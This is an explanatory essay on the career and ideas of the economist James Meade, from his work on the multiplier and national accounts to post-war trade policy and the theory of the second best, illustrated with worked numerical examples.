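# James Meade (1907–1995): an economist's career, ideas and influence

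## How Meade became an economist: Oxford, Keynes's Cambridge and Geneva, 1926–1940

James Meade (1907–1995) was a British economist who worked on unemployment, international trade and the distribution of property. He shared the 1977 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics with the Swedish economist Bertil Ohlin. He entered Oriel College, Oxford, in 1926 and took a first-class degree in Philosophy, Politics and Economics in 1930. Hertford College, Oxford, then elected him to a fellowship, and he taught there from 1931 to 1937. He worked for the League of Nations in Geneva from the end of 1937 until 1940, when he joined the Economic Section, the group of economists in the British Cabinet Office. He directed the Section in 1946–47. He held the Chair of Commerce at the London School of Economics (LSE) from 1947 to 1957 and the Chair of Political Economy at Cambridge from 1957 to 1968, and he kept publishing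 until the year of his death. The fullest account of his career is Howson's *James Meade* (2025), a thousand-page biography that draws heavily on archives.

### From classics to economics

According to Meade's *Autobiography* (1978), his education up to 1928 concentrated on Latin and Greek. He then switched to Oxford's new school of Philosophy, Politics and Economics out of concern about unemployment. In *A New Keynesian Approach to Full Employment*, Meade (1983) recalled that his generation thought it "both stupid and wicked" to leave men and machines idle while people went without things they needed.

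He also believed he already knew the cure. An aunt had introduced him to the writings of Major C. H. Douglas, the founder of the social credit movement. In his central claim, the "A + B theorem", Douglas divided a firm's payments into those made to people, such as wages and dividends (A), and those made to other firms, such as the cost of materials (B). The firm's prices must cover A plus B, but only A reaches people who buy its goods. Douglas concluded that the public can never afford everything industry produces, and that the state should hand out the missing money, partly as a "national dividend". Meade invited Douglas to Oxford and had lunch with him. In 1927 he read a paper on Douglas to a discussion group around the socialist economist G. D. H. Cole. According to *From James Meade's 'Social Dividend' to 'State Bonus'*, Meade told Van Trier, a historian of basic income, that the social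 reformer Beatrice Webb was there and "gave him hell".

Studying economics gradually persuaded Meade that Douglas's theorem was wrong. He refuted it with a numerical example in the opening chapter of his textbook, *An Introduction to Economic Analysis and Policy* (1936). In the example, a year's consumer goods cost £600 to make: £100 each for wages, interest, rent, raw materials, upkeep of machinery, and profit. The £300 of wages, interest and rent goes directly to consumers. A follower of Douglas would object that the £200 for materials and machinery pays for things made last year, whose makers have already spent their earnings on last year's goods. Meade replied that the makers of materials and machinery are now producing for next year, and are paying out £200 this year to do so. The remaining £100 is available to buy goods if the manufacturers spend their profit. If people save £200 of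 their income, the goods will still sell, provided that firms borrow the £200 and spend it on new equipment.

The economy can therefore generate enough spending to buy what it produces, though nothing guarantees that it will. Meade no longer believed in a permanent flaw that would need a permanent subsidy, but in an occasional shortfall that a government could correct. He kept the idea of paying consumers. In 1989 he wrote to Van Trier that Douglas had left "a deep impression" on him of how useful it was to give consumers money when resources lay idle.

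### The Circus and "Mr Meade's relation"

Hertford College sent Meade, its new fellow, to Cambridge for 1930–31 to learn economics before he taught it. He worked with the economist Dennis Robertson at Trinity College, arriving just as John Maynard Keynes published *A Treatise on Money*. Meade and four other younger economists, Richard Kahn, Joan and Austin Robinson, and Piero Sraffa, met weekly to argue over the book and became known as the Circus. Keynes took no part in the meetings, but Kahn reported the group's conclusions to him. Atkinson and Weale (2000) report in *James Edward Meade* that Meade's wife, Margaret, called Kahn a "messenger angel" for this.

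Meade summed up his education in three formulas. At Oxford he dropped A + B for MV = PT, in which the stock of money times the speed at which it circulates equals the price level times the volume of transactions. At Cambridge he replaced that with I = S, which means that investment equals saving. His contribution to the Circus was an explanation of what makes the two equal.

Suppose people save a quarter of each extra pound they receive, and the state borrows £100 to build a road. The road-builders receive £100, save £25 and spend £75. That £75 is income for shopkeepers and manufacturers, who save a quarter and spend the rest, and the process continues in ever smaller amounts.

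| Round | Extra income | Saved | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100 | £25 | £75 |
| 2 | £75 | £18.75 | £56.25 |
| 3 | £56.25 | £14.06 | £42.19 |
| All rounds | £400 | £100 | £300 |

If *s* is the share of extra income that people save, the rounds form a geometric series:

extra income = £100 × [1 + (1 − *s*) + (1 − *s*)² + …] = £100 ÷ *s*

If *s* is one quarter, income rises by £400, which is four times the original spending. This ratio is the *multiplier*. The extra saving is *s* times the extra income, or *s* × (£100 ÷ *s*), which is £100 because the *s* cancels out. So whatever fraction people save, as long as they save something, income rises until the new saving equals the new investment.

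This mattered for policy because a common objection to public works was that the state could only borrow savings that private firms would otherwise have used. By Meade's reasoning, the investment generates its own saving. His textbook includes two conditions for this. There must be idle workers and machines, or extra spending will only push up prices. The banks must also keep interest rates from rising, or private firms will cut their own investment.

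Kahn published the theory of the multiplier in the *Economic Journal* in June 1931, writing that his treatment was "fundamentally based on work of Mr Meade's". Keynes (1936), in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, credited Kahn with bringing the concept into economics. Keynes may not have been aware of Meade's contribution. Meade liked to tell how someone introduced him to Keynes by saying that Keynes surely knew "Mr Meade's relation", and Keynes, apparently thinking this meant a relative, looked round the room for a second person.

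Meade published his own account of the relation only in 1993 (Peterson, *James Meade*), and the delay left historians room to disagree. Dimand (1994), in *Mr. Meade's Relation, Kahn's Multiplier and the Chronology of the General Theory*, found that Kahn's 1931 article did not include a personal saving propensity, the share of extra income that people choose to save. It listed other "leakages", or ways in which money drops out of the round of spending. The version with a saving rate, which the table follows, appeared in Meade's work in 1933. Patinkin (1994), in a reply under the same title, saw no important difference between the 1931 and 1933 versions, but he did see one between both of those and the 1993 account. He took this as further evidence that economists had exaggerated the Circus's part in the *General Theory*. Meade himself claimed, half a century later, that the group had acted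 "to some extent" as midwives. Kahn acknowledged Meade in 1931, so Meade's part in the multiplier seems secure. The case for a larger influence on Keynes rests much more on the participants' memories.

### Managing demand by rule

By the winter of 1932–33 Britain had three million unemployed. Meade proposed what economists now call demand management, the use of taxes, public spending and interest rates to steer total spending in the economy. In his textbook he relied mainly on the banks, which should cut interest rates in a slump so that firms and households would borrow to build. Public works would provide temporary support. He wanted councils, utilities and state industries to plan their construction three to five years ahead, so that they could bring it forward when trade turned down and postpone it when trade recovered. They should borrow to pay for it, because higher taxes would make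 people cut their own spending.

Both tools are slow, and Meade worried that once prices and profits had begun to fall, a slump would keep getting worse by itself. People given money could spend it at once, so he proposed an unemployment fund whose contributions would exactly cover its benefits at a "standard" level of unemployment. When unemployment rose above that level, the Bank of England would print notes to cover the gap. When it fell below, the fund would take in more than it paid out, and the Bank would cancel the surplus notes. Meade thought this answered the fear of runaway inflation, since the printing would stop automatically once the idle workers had jobs.

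These proposals stood out because they were automatic. Each was a policy rule, a formula fixed in advance that tied a tax or a payment to the state of the economy. The alternative is discretion, under which ministers judge each situation as it arises. Meade sketched a sales tax of 5 per cent in any month when unemployment was between 15 and 20 per cent, 10 per cent when it was between 10 and 15 per cent, and a higher rate when it was below 10 per cent. A similar sliding scale would divide a fixed £100 million a year between repaying the national debt and building public works. Ordinary budgets came only once a year, and he would rely on them for this task only if the government had the "power, intelligence, and courage" to change taxes at the right moment.

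Atkinson and Weale guess that speed was Meade's only motive. They find no sign that he foresaw the case for rules that Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made in 1977, when they argued that a government free to choose afresh each year will be tempted to break promises that people have relied on.

Meade devoted a book to the idea, *Consumers' Credits and Unemployment*, in 1938. The state would make a monthly payment to people on lower incomes: old-age pensioners, workers in the state pension scheme, and those workers' wives and children. The payment would grow as unemployment rose and shrink as it fell, stopping when the unemployment rate was between 11 and 13 per cent. Below that range, the state would levy a tax instead. He chose the range because he attributed an unemployment rate of about 12 per cent to causes that extra spending could not cure, such as derelict industries and the ordinary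 gaps between jobs.

Reviewers liked the principle better than the details. Honor Croome, in The Spectator's *Practical Social Credits* (1938), called the credits adaptable and quick, but noted that the majority who keep their jobs in a slump would see their standard of living fall when times improved. Meade suggested that government propaganda might persuade them to buy durable goods that would outlast the boom. Croome also thought the scheme would need a freely floating exchange rate and the cooperation of the banks, and rated its political prospects "rather dim".

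Keynes reviewed the book too, in the *Economic Journal*. According to Van Trier, Keynes objected that the scheme would smooth out fluctuations without necessarily raising average employment, that Meade had not compared it with spending the same money on investment, and that his distinction between curable and incurable unemployment was shaky. Keynes advised him to attach the plan to the existing social insurance system, and Meade did so in 1942 with a scheme to vary insurance contributions.

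The doubt about the split looks the most serious in hindsight, because the rule depended on the unemployment rate chosen to trigger it. By Meade's later figures, unemployment in Britain was 1 to 3 per cent in the 1950s and 1960s. He came to think that governments had expanded the economy too much in those years, but a scheme with its crossover at 12 per cent would have started taxing people long before unemployment fell to anywhere near 3 per cent.

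### The textbook and the 1937 model

*An Introduction to Economic Analysis and Policy* came out in the same year as the *General Theory* and is arguably the first Keynesian textbook. Joan Robinson read most of it in manuscript. Meade put unemployment first because curing it, unlike redistribution, "requires no change of heart and offends no vested interests". Later parts cover monopoly, the distribution of income, the best size of population and capital stock, and international economics. Meade disclaims all originality in the preface, but Atkinson and Weale disagree. They point to his treatment of how poverty keeps children out of education that would pay for itself, and to his rule that an economy with no growth should accumulate capital until the rate of interest falls to zero.

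In September 1936 Meade presented "A Simplified Model of Mr Keynes' System" at an Econometric Society conference in Oxford, and the *Review of Economic Studies* published it in 1937. Keynes had written his theory mostly in prose, and Meade turned it into a set of simultaneous equations. HET Website's *The Hicks-Hansen IS-LM Model* groups this work with similar attempts by Roy Harrod and Oskar Lange. The aim was to show how the theory's two halves, effective demand and liquidity preference, fit together. In the first, spending on consumption and investment determines output and employment; in the second, people's wish to hold money helps to determine the interest rate. Neither half can be solved alone, because investment depends on the interest rate and the demand for money depends on income.

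At the same session, John Hicks presented a paper with much the same content and a diagram of two crossing curves. The diagram took the audience's attention, according to Lizarazu Alanez's *El modelo algebraico de J. E. Meade* (2001), and became the IS-LM model that students still learn. But Meade's algebra bears on whether wage cuts would cure unemployment, a question that divided economists in the 1930s. Assous shows that, because Meade gave expectations an explicit role, his model includes cases in which falling money wages go together with falling output and employment.

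### Advice to Labour, and the social dividend

While teaching at Oxford, Meade also wrote for the Labour Party, then a small minority in Parliament. He belonged to the New Fabian Research Bureau, which Cole had set up in 1931, and in June 1934 he gave it a paper on the exchange policy of a socialist government. His "Outline of Economic Policy for a Labour Government" (1935) had four aims, according to the posthumous compilation of his work *On Citizen's Income and related topics*: ending unemployment, a tariff policy to help end it, state ownership of certain industries, and a more equal distribution of income. Cole and the economist Evan Durbin advised against publishing the paper, and it remained unpublished until 1988.

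It contains his first known use of the term "social dividend". Meade reasoned that taxes on capital would gradually let the state own property free of debt, and it could then share part of the profits among citizens. The state could pay out more when industry had few projects worth financing, and invest more when new openings appeared. In the 1936 textbook, he made the payment equal and universal and added taxation as a second way to fund it.

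Meade could not remember where he got the idea. Cole published a very similar proposal under the same name in 1935, and Van Trier thinks Cole was the most likely source. Dennis and Mabel Milner had put forward an earlier British scheme, the "State Bonus", in 1918. One of its chief campaigners, Bertram Pickard, was a friend of the Meades in Geneva, but Meade did not learn of Pickard's part in it until 1991.

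Van Trier also identifies a tension in the idea, which Meade never fully resolved. A payment meant to steer demand has to vary with the economy, while one meant to protect people from poverty should stay steady. The 1938 credits were meant to steer demand and went only to people on lower incomes. The social dividend in his late books is mainly meant to give everyone a secure income.

### Geneva

At the end of 1937 Meade took leave from Oxford to edit the League of Nations' *World Economic Survey*, an annual review that had grown out of a volume by Ohlin. He produced the issues for 1937–38 and 1938–39. The work let him compare how different governments had responded to the Depression, after years of arguing mostly from theory and British experience. It also took him across Europe as war approached. He was in Prague shortly before the Munich agreement of September 1938, and turned back at Bucharest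 when he heard that France had mobilised.

His colleagues included Gottfried Haberler, Ragnar Nurkse, Tjalling Koopmans and Jan Tinbergen, and he joined their discussions of Tinbergen's attempts to measure the business cycle statistically. In the first months of the war he wrote *The Economic Basis of a Durable Peace* (1940), a short book on the international order that should follow the war. He left Geneva in May 1940, as the German army broke through in France, and in mid-June he started work in the War Cabinet Offices in London.

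## In wartime government: national accounts, full employment and world trade, 1940–1947

In June 1940 Meade joined a group that advised ministers on the war economy and collected statistics for them. In January 1941 the government divided these tasks between a new Central Statistical Office and the Economic Section, which John Jewkes and then Lionel Robbins directed. The Section's work ranged from post-war planning to points rationing, which gave each person a fixed number of points to spend on a range of foods. Atkinson and Weale report that Meade called the job a "heaven of applied analysis". He once told a senior Treasury official that tobacco would run short unless the government rationed it or let its price rise. The official replied that "things are not that simple", but Meade later saw him at the end of a long queue for tobacco.

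### The cost of the war

Keynes had set out the central economic problem in his pamphlet *How to Pay for the War* (1940). Extra government spending in a slump puts idle workers and machines to use, but in a war few stay idle for long, and more aircraft and shells soon mean fewer goods for civilians. The workers who make the shells still want to spend their wages. Unless the government taxes that money away or people save it, buyers will bid up prices. Keynes wanted to hold back part of people's pay until after the war.

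To decide how much to hold back, the Treasury needed to know how large the national income was and where it went. When an MP asked for the figure in July 1940, the minister's full reply was: "No official estimates of the national income are available" (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 23 July 1940). The Inland Revenue had made the last internal estimate in 1929.

Meade designed a set of national accounts, linked tables in which each group's payment is another group's receipt. In an economy without foreign trade, for example, firms might pay out 100 in wages, profits and other incomes. Households spend 70 of this, pay 20 in tax and save 10. The government spends 30, funded by the 20 in tax and 10 in borrowing.

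| Group | Receives | Pays |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 70 from households, 30 from the government | 100 in incomes |
| Households | 100 in incomes | 70 for goods, 20 in tax, 10 into savings |
| Government | 20 in tax, 10 in loans | 30 for goods |

Firms take in exactly what they pay out, and the government borrows exactly what households save. These links also reveal mistakes. If the tax office's figures implied that households had saved 10, but the Treasury's showed that they had lent the government 15, at least one figure would be wrong.

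Now suppose that the government needs 40 of output instead of 30, and that firms already produce all they can. That leaves 60 for civilians. If households still try to spend 70, buyers want 110 of goods and firms have only 100 to sell. The difference of 10 is the *inflationary gap*. The government can close it with 10 more in tax, provided that people pay it by cutting their spending and not their saving. Or it can persuade households to save 20 instead of 10, and then borrow those savings.

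If it does neither, consumer prices will rise by about a sixth, until 70 of spending buys only what 60 bought before. The extra 10 goes to firms as profit, which the government can then tax or borrow, so the accounts balance in this case too. The Chancellor of the Exchequer, Kingsley Wood, said in his budget speech that the national accounts "will always balance", and that the danger lies in balancing them by something other than taxes, genuine savings and the government's other resources (Hansard, 7 April 1941).

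### The April 1941 budget

Meade needed help with the statistics, and in the summer of 1940 Richard Stone joined him. Stone was a young Cambridge economist who had been handling shipping and oil figures at the Ministry of Economic Warfare. Stone (1984), in *Short Autobiography*, recalled that by December they had estimates to show Keynes, who was then advising the Treasury. Keynes pressed for publication, and the estimates came out with the budget as the second half of a White Paper, a government policy document.

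Meade and Stone filled three tables. The first covered national income and expenditure, and the second covered personal income, spending and saving. The third compared the money the government needed from private sources with the money available there, which was the question Keynes had posed. They could not measure every item, so they calculated some as the amount needed to make the two sides equal. Tables built in this way balance even when their figures are wrong. But the first two tables drew largely on different sources from the third, and for 1940 the sum of their balancing items came close to the third table's. This encouraged Stone to think that the results were "not grossly inaccurate". Meade and Stone (1941) explained their methods in *The Construction of Tables of National Income, Expenditure, Savings and Investment*, published in the *Economic Journal*.

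A New Zealand newspaper, the *Nelson Evening Mail* (1942), in *Britain Not Inflating Currency*, printed some of the White Paper's main figures:

| | 1938 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| National income | £4,415 million | £5,585 million |
| Share of wages in national income | 41% | 44% |
| Personal saving | £151 million | £608 million |
| Spending on food, drink and tobacco | £1,648 million | £1,973 million |

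Personal saving had quadrupled, while the increase in spending on food, drink and tobacco came from higher prices. Official tables published after the war put national income at £4,707 million in 1938 and £6,066 million in 1940. The first estimates were 6 to 8 per cent lower than these figures, though changes of definition may explain part of the difference. This seems a good result for a first attempt in wartime.

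Wood used the figures to argue that the government had so far avoided inflationary finance. It had spent about £4,650 million in the first eighteen months of the war. Taxes had covered £2,000 million and overseas resources £1,000 million. The remaining £1,650 million came from surpluses in government insurance funds, from money that firms had set aside for repairs they could not yet carry out, and above all from new savings.

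According to Hansard, Wood forecast domestic government spending of about £3,700 million for the coming year, against £2,055 million in the first year of the war. He estimated the gap at around £500 million. Hansard also reports that he expected extra saving to close £200–300 million of it and proposed to raise about £250 million a year in new taxes to deal with the rest.

He also warned MPs not to expect such tables every year. One MP hoped they would become "a kind of national balance sheet" (Hansard, 9 April 1941). The government did continue to publish them, and by the 1943 budget it had revised the earlier estimates and added a price index for consumer goods (Hansard, 12 April 1943).

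### Who deserves the credit

Meade spent only three months in the Central Statistical Office before he returned to the Economic Section. Stone ran the accounts until the end of the war and then led the work that produced the United Nations' standard system of national accounts. He won the Nobel Memorial Prize for it in 1984, seven years after Meade shared his with Ohlin for work on international trade. According to the economist Mark Perlman, Meade told him at their last meeting that he would rather have shared a prize with Stone for the national accounts.

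Meade had a good claim to a share of the credit for the national accounts. Atkinson and Weale credit him with the framework of linked accounts, and Stone with showing how it connected to the total for national income. Deaton (2008), in *Stone, John Richard Nicholas (1913–1991)*, similarly writes that Stone "developed and made his own" Meade's "original vision". The United States and Canada already had more detailed estimates of national income, but according to Stone they did not set them out as balancing accounts. Stone himself thought the 1941 tables "hardly amounted to a set of national accounts".

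In *John Maynard Keynes and the Development of National Accounts in Britain*, Tily (2009) argues that much of the literature has misunderstood or misrepresented Keynes's role, and that he was a theorist and compiler of national accounts as well as a supporter. Keynes had put his own estimates in an appendix to *How to Pay for the War*, using Colin Clark's statistics but a different definition of income.

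Fright (2020) argues in *The moments of, and movements for national accounts* that historians have given Keynes too much credit for the decision to publish. In early 1941 *The Economist*, following Clark's definition, put the national income at £8,120 million. Frederick Pethick-Lawrence, a leading opposition politician, quoted £8,000 million in Parliament, and the government needed an official figure to answer with. Yet part of Fright's evidence is a letter in which Keynes warned the Treasury about these "fabulous figures", so the two explanations overlap. *The Economist* later accepted that its estimate had counted depreciation, the wearing out of equipment, twice.

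This work built on earlier research. Clark had estimated Britain's national income throughout the 1930s with little official help. *Constructing National Income in Britain, 1907-41* (Tribe, 2005) traces the data to the first Census of Production in 1907 and the framework to the then-new Keynesian economics. On this evidence, Meade's own contribution was the double-entry design. This was a large contribution because it replaced a single disputed total with a set of figures that officials could check against one another.

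### The 1944 White Paper

In May 1944 the government published its White Paper on Employment Policy, accepting responsibility for keeping employment "high and stable" after the war. Meade had written the first draft. Many others then worked on it, and senior Treasury officials objected strongly. Atkinson and Weale write that the White Paper is generally regarded as the basis of the full-employment policy that governments of both parties followed until 1976.

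Meade's most personal contribution to the White Paper was an appendix on social insurance. Workers and their employers would pay a standard weekly contribution based on an average unemployment rate, assumed for illustration to be 8 per cent. Contributions would fall automatically when unemployment rose above the average, leaving people with more to spend, and rise when it fell below. The scheme had the same purpose as his consumer credits of 1938 but used a payment that the state already collected every week.

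Keynes doubted at first that Meade's proposal would work. If people could rely on a tax cut only for "an indefinitely short period", he wrote, it might do little to raise their spending. This is a serious objection, since people who expect a cut to end soon have good reason to save the money. It applies less to workers with no savings, who would probably spend most of any increase in take-home pay. Keynes later changed his mind: "Personally, I like Meade's social security proposal." William Beveridge, whose 1942 report had set out the plan for post-war social insurance, remained sceptical. He said he had devised plenty of similar schemes himself when unemployment insurance was new, and no longer expected much of them in practice.

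The 8 per cent standard for unemployment turned out to be far too high, as the 12 per cent in the 1938 scheme had been, so contributions would have stayed above their standard rate for two decades. Ministers could have lowered the 8 per cent figure, but they would have had to judge what level of unemployment was normal. Meade wanted a rule so that policy would not depend on such judgements.

Meade and Beveridge also disagreed about how low unemployment could go. In *Full Employment in a Free Society* (1944), Beveridge set a target of 3 per cent. Meade compared the book with the White Paper in a note for Lord Woolton, the Minister of Reconstruction. Meade hoped for unemployment below 8 per cent, but thought it "certainly unwise" for the government to adopt a public target as low as Beveridge's.

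Meade argued that when the state supports the unemployed, trade unions can pay more attention to members in work than to people without jobs. If the government also promises to keep demand high, workers have less reason to moderate their wage claims, because they no longer expect to lose their jobs if wages rise. He called this perhaps "the gravest danger" of combining better social security with high demand for labour.

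For some twenty-five years Beveridge's figure looked right, and even a little cautious. Then inflation became severe in the 1970s, and governments gave up the commitment to full employment. Atkinson and Weale think Meade's remarks anticipated both why the policy ended and the reforms of the 1980s, which aimed to strengthen incentives to work. The price of oil also rose steeply in the 1970s, so the decade is an imperfect test. Still, Meade had identified a problem in 1944 that the White Paper's methods could not solve, and he spent much of his later career working on it.

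### A plan for world trade

Meade was planning for international trade at the same time. *A Proposal for an International Commercial Union*, dated 25 July 1942, was his companion to Keynes's plan for a clearing union, an international bank that would lend to countries temporarily buying more abroad than they sold. Such loans would give a country time to recover without blocking imports, and Meade wanted rules to stop countries from blocking them anyway. Members would limit protection of their own producers and treat one another's goods alike, except under arrangements such as the preferences within the British Empire.

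Hugh Dalton, the Labour President of the Board of Trade, borrowed Meade part-time to develop the plan, and the Board adopted it later that year. Meade defended it against officials from the Dominions, especially Australia, and discussed it in Washington with a British delegation in autumn 1943. In December 1945 the British and American governments published joint proposals for a conference on trade and employment. Meade represented Britain in the preparatory talks, which opened in London in October 1946 and moved to Geneva in April 1947.

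The negotiators were working on two agreements. The larger was the charter of an International Trade Organization (ITO), and Meade drafted its clauses on employment. A conference in Havana approved the charter in 1948, but the United States rejected it and the organisation never came into being. The smaller was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). According to *The Genesis of the GATT* (Irwin, Mavroidis and Sykes, 2013), countries negotiated it in three short rounds of talks in 1946 and 1947. The GATT preserved many of the charter's principles and became the main set of rules for world trade.

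Percivale Liesching, a senior official, cabled Meade that he would be thinking of him "as the architect" when the negotiators recorded their agreement on trade policy. Meade noted his "infinite pleasure" in his diary. VoxEU describes Meade as one of the first to see the need for an international agreement, and finds that his paper influenced British policymakers and anticipated many features of GATT. His influence on the British position therefore seems well established, but his influence on GATT itself is harder to measure because American officials also wanted rules to lower trade barriers and might have arrived at something similar without him.

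### Exchange rates by rule

Meade also helped prepare for the Bretton Woods conference of July 1944, where governments agreed on a system of fixed exchange rates that a country could change only to correct a fundamental imbalance. He would have preferred rates that changed by formula because, as with employment, he feared that governments left to decide for themselves would act too late. Under his system, a country's exchange rate would rise automatically when it gained foreign currency reserves and fall when it lost them, which would make its exports cheaper abroad and its imports more expensive at home. He later called this the "Queen Mary" system, after the liner that carried the British delegation to America in 1943.

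Atkinson and Weale conclude that the Bretton Woods system eventually collapsed because it was too rigid, which supports Meade's diagnosis. But this does not show that his formula would have lasted longer. He assumed that governments would control private capital movements, so that a fall in reserves would mean a country was spending more on imports than it earned. Once investors could move money freely, reserves might fall because investors expected the currency to fall, and the formula would then have caused the fall they expected.

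### Dalton and the Treasury

Meade succeeded Robbins as director of the Economic Section in January 1946. He sympathised with the Labour government that had taken office the previous July, and Dalton, now Chancellor, had chaired the party committee for which Meade wrote his "Outline" in 1935. But he guarded his independence, and was embarrassed when someone introduced him as a young Labour economist at a dinner given by the Chancellor. He wrote in his diary, "I am nothing of the sort. I am a Civil Servant."

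Meade and Keynes disagreed at their last meeting, in April 1946. Meade's staff had prepared an economic survey for 1946–47, and Keynes objected to its reliance on forecasts. Keynes died a few days later. Meade was much saddened, and in his diary he described Keynes as "the greatest genius I have ever met".

Meade and Dalton disagreed about how to make a budget. Meade wanted to plan taxes and spending as part of a policy for the whole economy, which meant discussing them widely within government. Dalton thought this would endanger the budget's secrecy. He had taught economics at the LSE himself and, according to Atkinson and Weale, felt no strong need for economic advice. The strain of these arguments made Meade increasingly ill, and he resigned in 1947.

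Two colleagues from the Section, Alec Cairncross and Nita Watts, later praised Meade's "rare clarity of mind" and his flair for seeing how a new institution would work. They also thought his successor, Robert Hall, was better suited to Whitehall. Hall could tell when he had lost an argument and would move on to a better one, while Meade was prepared to make sixteen points to a meeting that had unanimously taken the opposite view. In September 1947 Meade moved to the LSE, where he set out to develop the economic theory he had relied on in government.

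## The theory of international economic policy and the 1977 Nobel Prize

Meade did the work that won him the Nobel Prize during his ten years at the LSE. His first book there was a short one on how many of Britain's wartime rationing schemes, licences and price controls the Labour government should keep after the war.

### Planning by prices

In *Planning and the Price Mechanism* (1948), Meade proposed what he called a "liberal-socialist" solution. He thought the state should aim for full employment, a fairer distribution of income and property, and balanced foreign payments, and should take over some monopolies. Otherwise it should rely on the price mechanism, in which prices and wages guide what firms produce and which resources they use. The Spectator's review, *Market Socialism* (1948), explained that Meade wanted to plan the conditions in which firms produce rather than production itself.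 His tools included public spending, taxes, interest rates and a single levy on capital.

Meade opposed controls, arguing that officials who allocate steel by quantity have no common measure for comparing a bridge with a batch of saucepans. If steel has a price, each firm can compare that price with what the steel would earn it, and the firms with the least valuable uses drop out. Meade also objected that controls encourage black markets and corruption, and that they let an anonymous official decide who may travel abroad (Reisman, 2018, *Economic Planning*). Oliver Franks, who had worked at the Ministry of Supply, thought the war had shown that good controllers get good results. Meade replied that wartime success was a poor guide to peacetime, when only ordinary people could judge how much they valued different goods.

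Richard Kahn, Meade's old colleague from the Circus, wrote a critical sixteen-page review of the 130-page book. He complained that Meade left too many questions open and did not make clear what he wanted the planners to do. Reisman thinks Kahn was half right. Kahn had expected a book about planners giving orders, but by "planning" Meade meant little more than moderate economic policy. Meade did leave much open, because he believed that the right policy depended on circumstances. He set out those circumstances at far greater length in his next book.

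### Jobs and the balance of payments

In *The Balance of Payments* (1951), the first volume of *The Theory of International Economic Policy*, Meade asked how a government could achieve internal and external balance at once. *Internal balance* then meant full employment, and *external balance* meant a balance of payments that the country could sustain. Under the Bretton Woods system, with capital movements restricted, a country with a lasting trade deficit would eventually run out of foreign currency.

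At a fixed exchange rate, the government's main tool is demand management. More spending creates jobs, but people spend part of their extra income on imports. Whether the aims of full employment and balanced international payments conflict depends on where the country starts.

| Starting point | Spending needed for internal balance | Spending needed for external balance | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
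| Recession and deficit | More | Less | Yes |
| Recession and surplus | More | More | No |
| Inflation and deficit | Less | Less | No |
| Inflation and surplus | Less | More | Yes |

In 1955 the United States had a surplus and rising prices, and it kept interest rates high to fight inflation. According to Reisman, Meade wanted the country to cut interest rates and accept faster inflation, so that Americans would import more and countries short of dollars would not have to cut back.

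A recession with a trade deficit was the more painful conflict. Suppose a country produces 960 but could produce 1,000 at full employment. Its people, firms and government spend 970, so it has a trade deficit of 10. A quarter of any extra income is spent on imports.

| Policy | Domestic spending | Trade balance | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 970 | −10 | 960 |
| Raise spending only | 1,020 | −20 | 1,000 |
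| Cut spending only | 920 | 0 | 920 |
| Raise spending and devalue | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

If the government only raises spending, output rises by 40 and imports by 10, so the deficit doubles. If it only cuts spending, it removes the deficit by making the recession twice as deep. To reach both aims, it must raise domestic spending to 1,000 and devalue the currency to boost exports and curb imports. The devaluation has to improve trade by 20, enough to cover the original deficit and the extra imports at full employment.

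Meade therefore wanted exchange rates that could move, as he had in the 1940s. Milton Friedman, the American free-market economist, wanted them to move freely. Friedman wrote to Meade in January 1953 that countries would then not need to coordinate their policies, because inflation would mainly hurt the country that caused it. Meade replied that a country should first be sure it could control its own inflation. Reisman thinks this reply missed Friedman's point that people would not tolerate inflation once they saw its effect on their currency. But Meade had reason to worry, since Britain floated the pound in 1972 and its inflation passed 20 per cent within a few years.

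*The Balance of Payments* soon influenced policymakers and other economists, but it was hard to read. The economist Harry Johnson noted in a review that Meade had reduced 28,781,143,379 possible combinations of policies to 399 cases, which was still too many. Johnson also complained that without footnotes citing other economists, readers could not tell which ideas were new. Meade later answered that anyone analysing policy has to say what each policy does under each set of conditions. In the preface to his second volume he thanked Johnson for the "admirable taxonomic classification of possible cases" in one of Johnson's own papers. Meade's defence is fair, but Atkinson and Weale think that because of his style, his ideas often reached a wider audience only through less original but more concise writers.

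### Second best

In the second volume, *Trade and Welfare* (1955), Meade examined the arguments for controlling trade and the movement of workers and capital. In an economy with no other distortions, such controls are usually harmful. He asked what a government should do when it cannot remove another distortion, such as a tax or an entrenched monopoly. The best policy still available in that case is called the *second best*.

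For example, suppose that butter costs 100 pence a pound to make and a tax raises its price to 120. Someone who buys one more pound values it at about 120, so the country gains 20. Imported margarine costs 50 and has no tariff. If the government puts a tariff of *t* pence on margarine, some people will switch to butter. Suppose they buy one more pound of butter for every two pounds of margarine they give up. Each pound of margarine they give up was worth about *t* more to them than it cost the country, so the net gain from the switch is:

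20 − 2*t*

This is positive until *t* reaches 10 pence, which is therefore the best tariff. Raising it further would harm margarine buyers more than it would help by encouraging people to buy butter. If the government could abolish the butter tax, there would be no case for the tariff.

Meade used the theory of the second best constructively, looking for the tax or tariff that would partly offset an existing distortion even though it created a new one. Atkinson and Weale consider this approach characteristic of him. The theory is better known from an article by Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster (1956–57), from which economists drew the bleaker lesson that nothing general can be said about the best policy when an economy has distortions.

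The two views are compatible. The answer of 10 pence depends on how readily people switch from margarine to butter, which cannot be worked out from a general principle. But a government that can measure it can choose a sensible tariff. The practical danger is that almost any industry can point to some distortion and ask for protection, and few governments have good enough figures to check the claim.

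Meade also had to decide how to add up different people's gains and losses. He drafted most of the book using the compensation principle, under which a change counts as an improvement if the winners could fully compensate the losers, whether or not they do. He found that this led to very negative conclusions, so he returned to an older method, giving explicit weights to different people's gains and losses. Suppose a tariff earns landowners £100 and costs poor families £80. It passes the compensation test, but if a pound matters one and a half times as much to the poor families, their loss counts as £120 and the tariff does more harm than good. Economists can disagree about the weights and still use the method. Later work on cost-benefit analysis and taxation used similar methods, mostly rediscovered independently.

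Customs unions were an important application of the theory of second best. Members of a customs union abolish tariffs on one another's goods and charge a common tariff on goods from elsewhere. According to El-Agraa's *Theory of Customs Unions* (1989), economists used to assume that any such union was beneficial because it was a step towards free trade. Jacob Viner challenged this view in 1950, and Meade built on Viner's work in his lectures *The Theory of Customs Unions* (1955), using the Netherlands and Belgium as his example.

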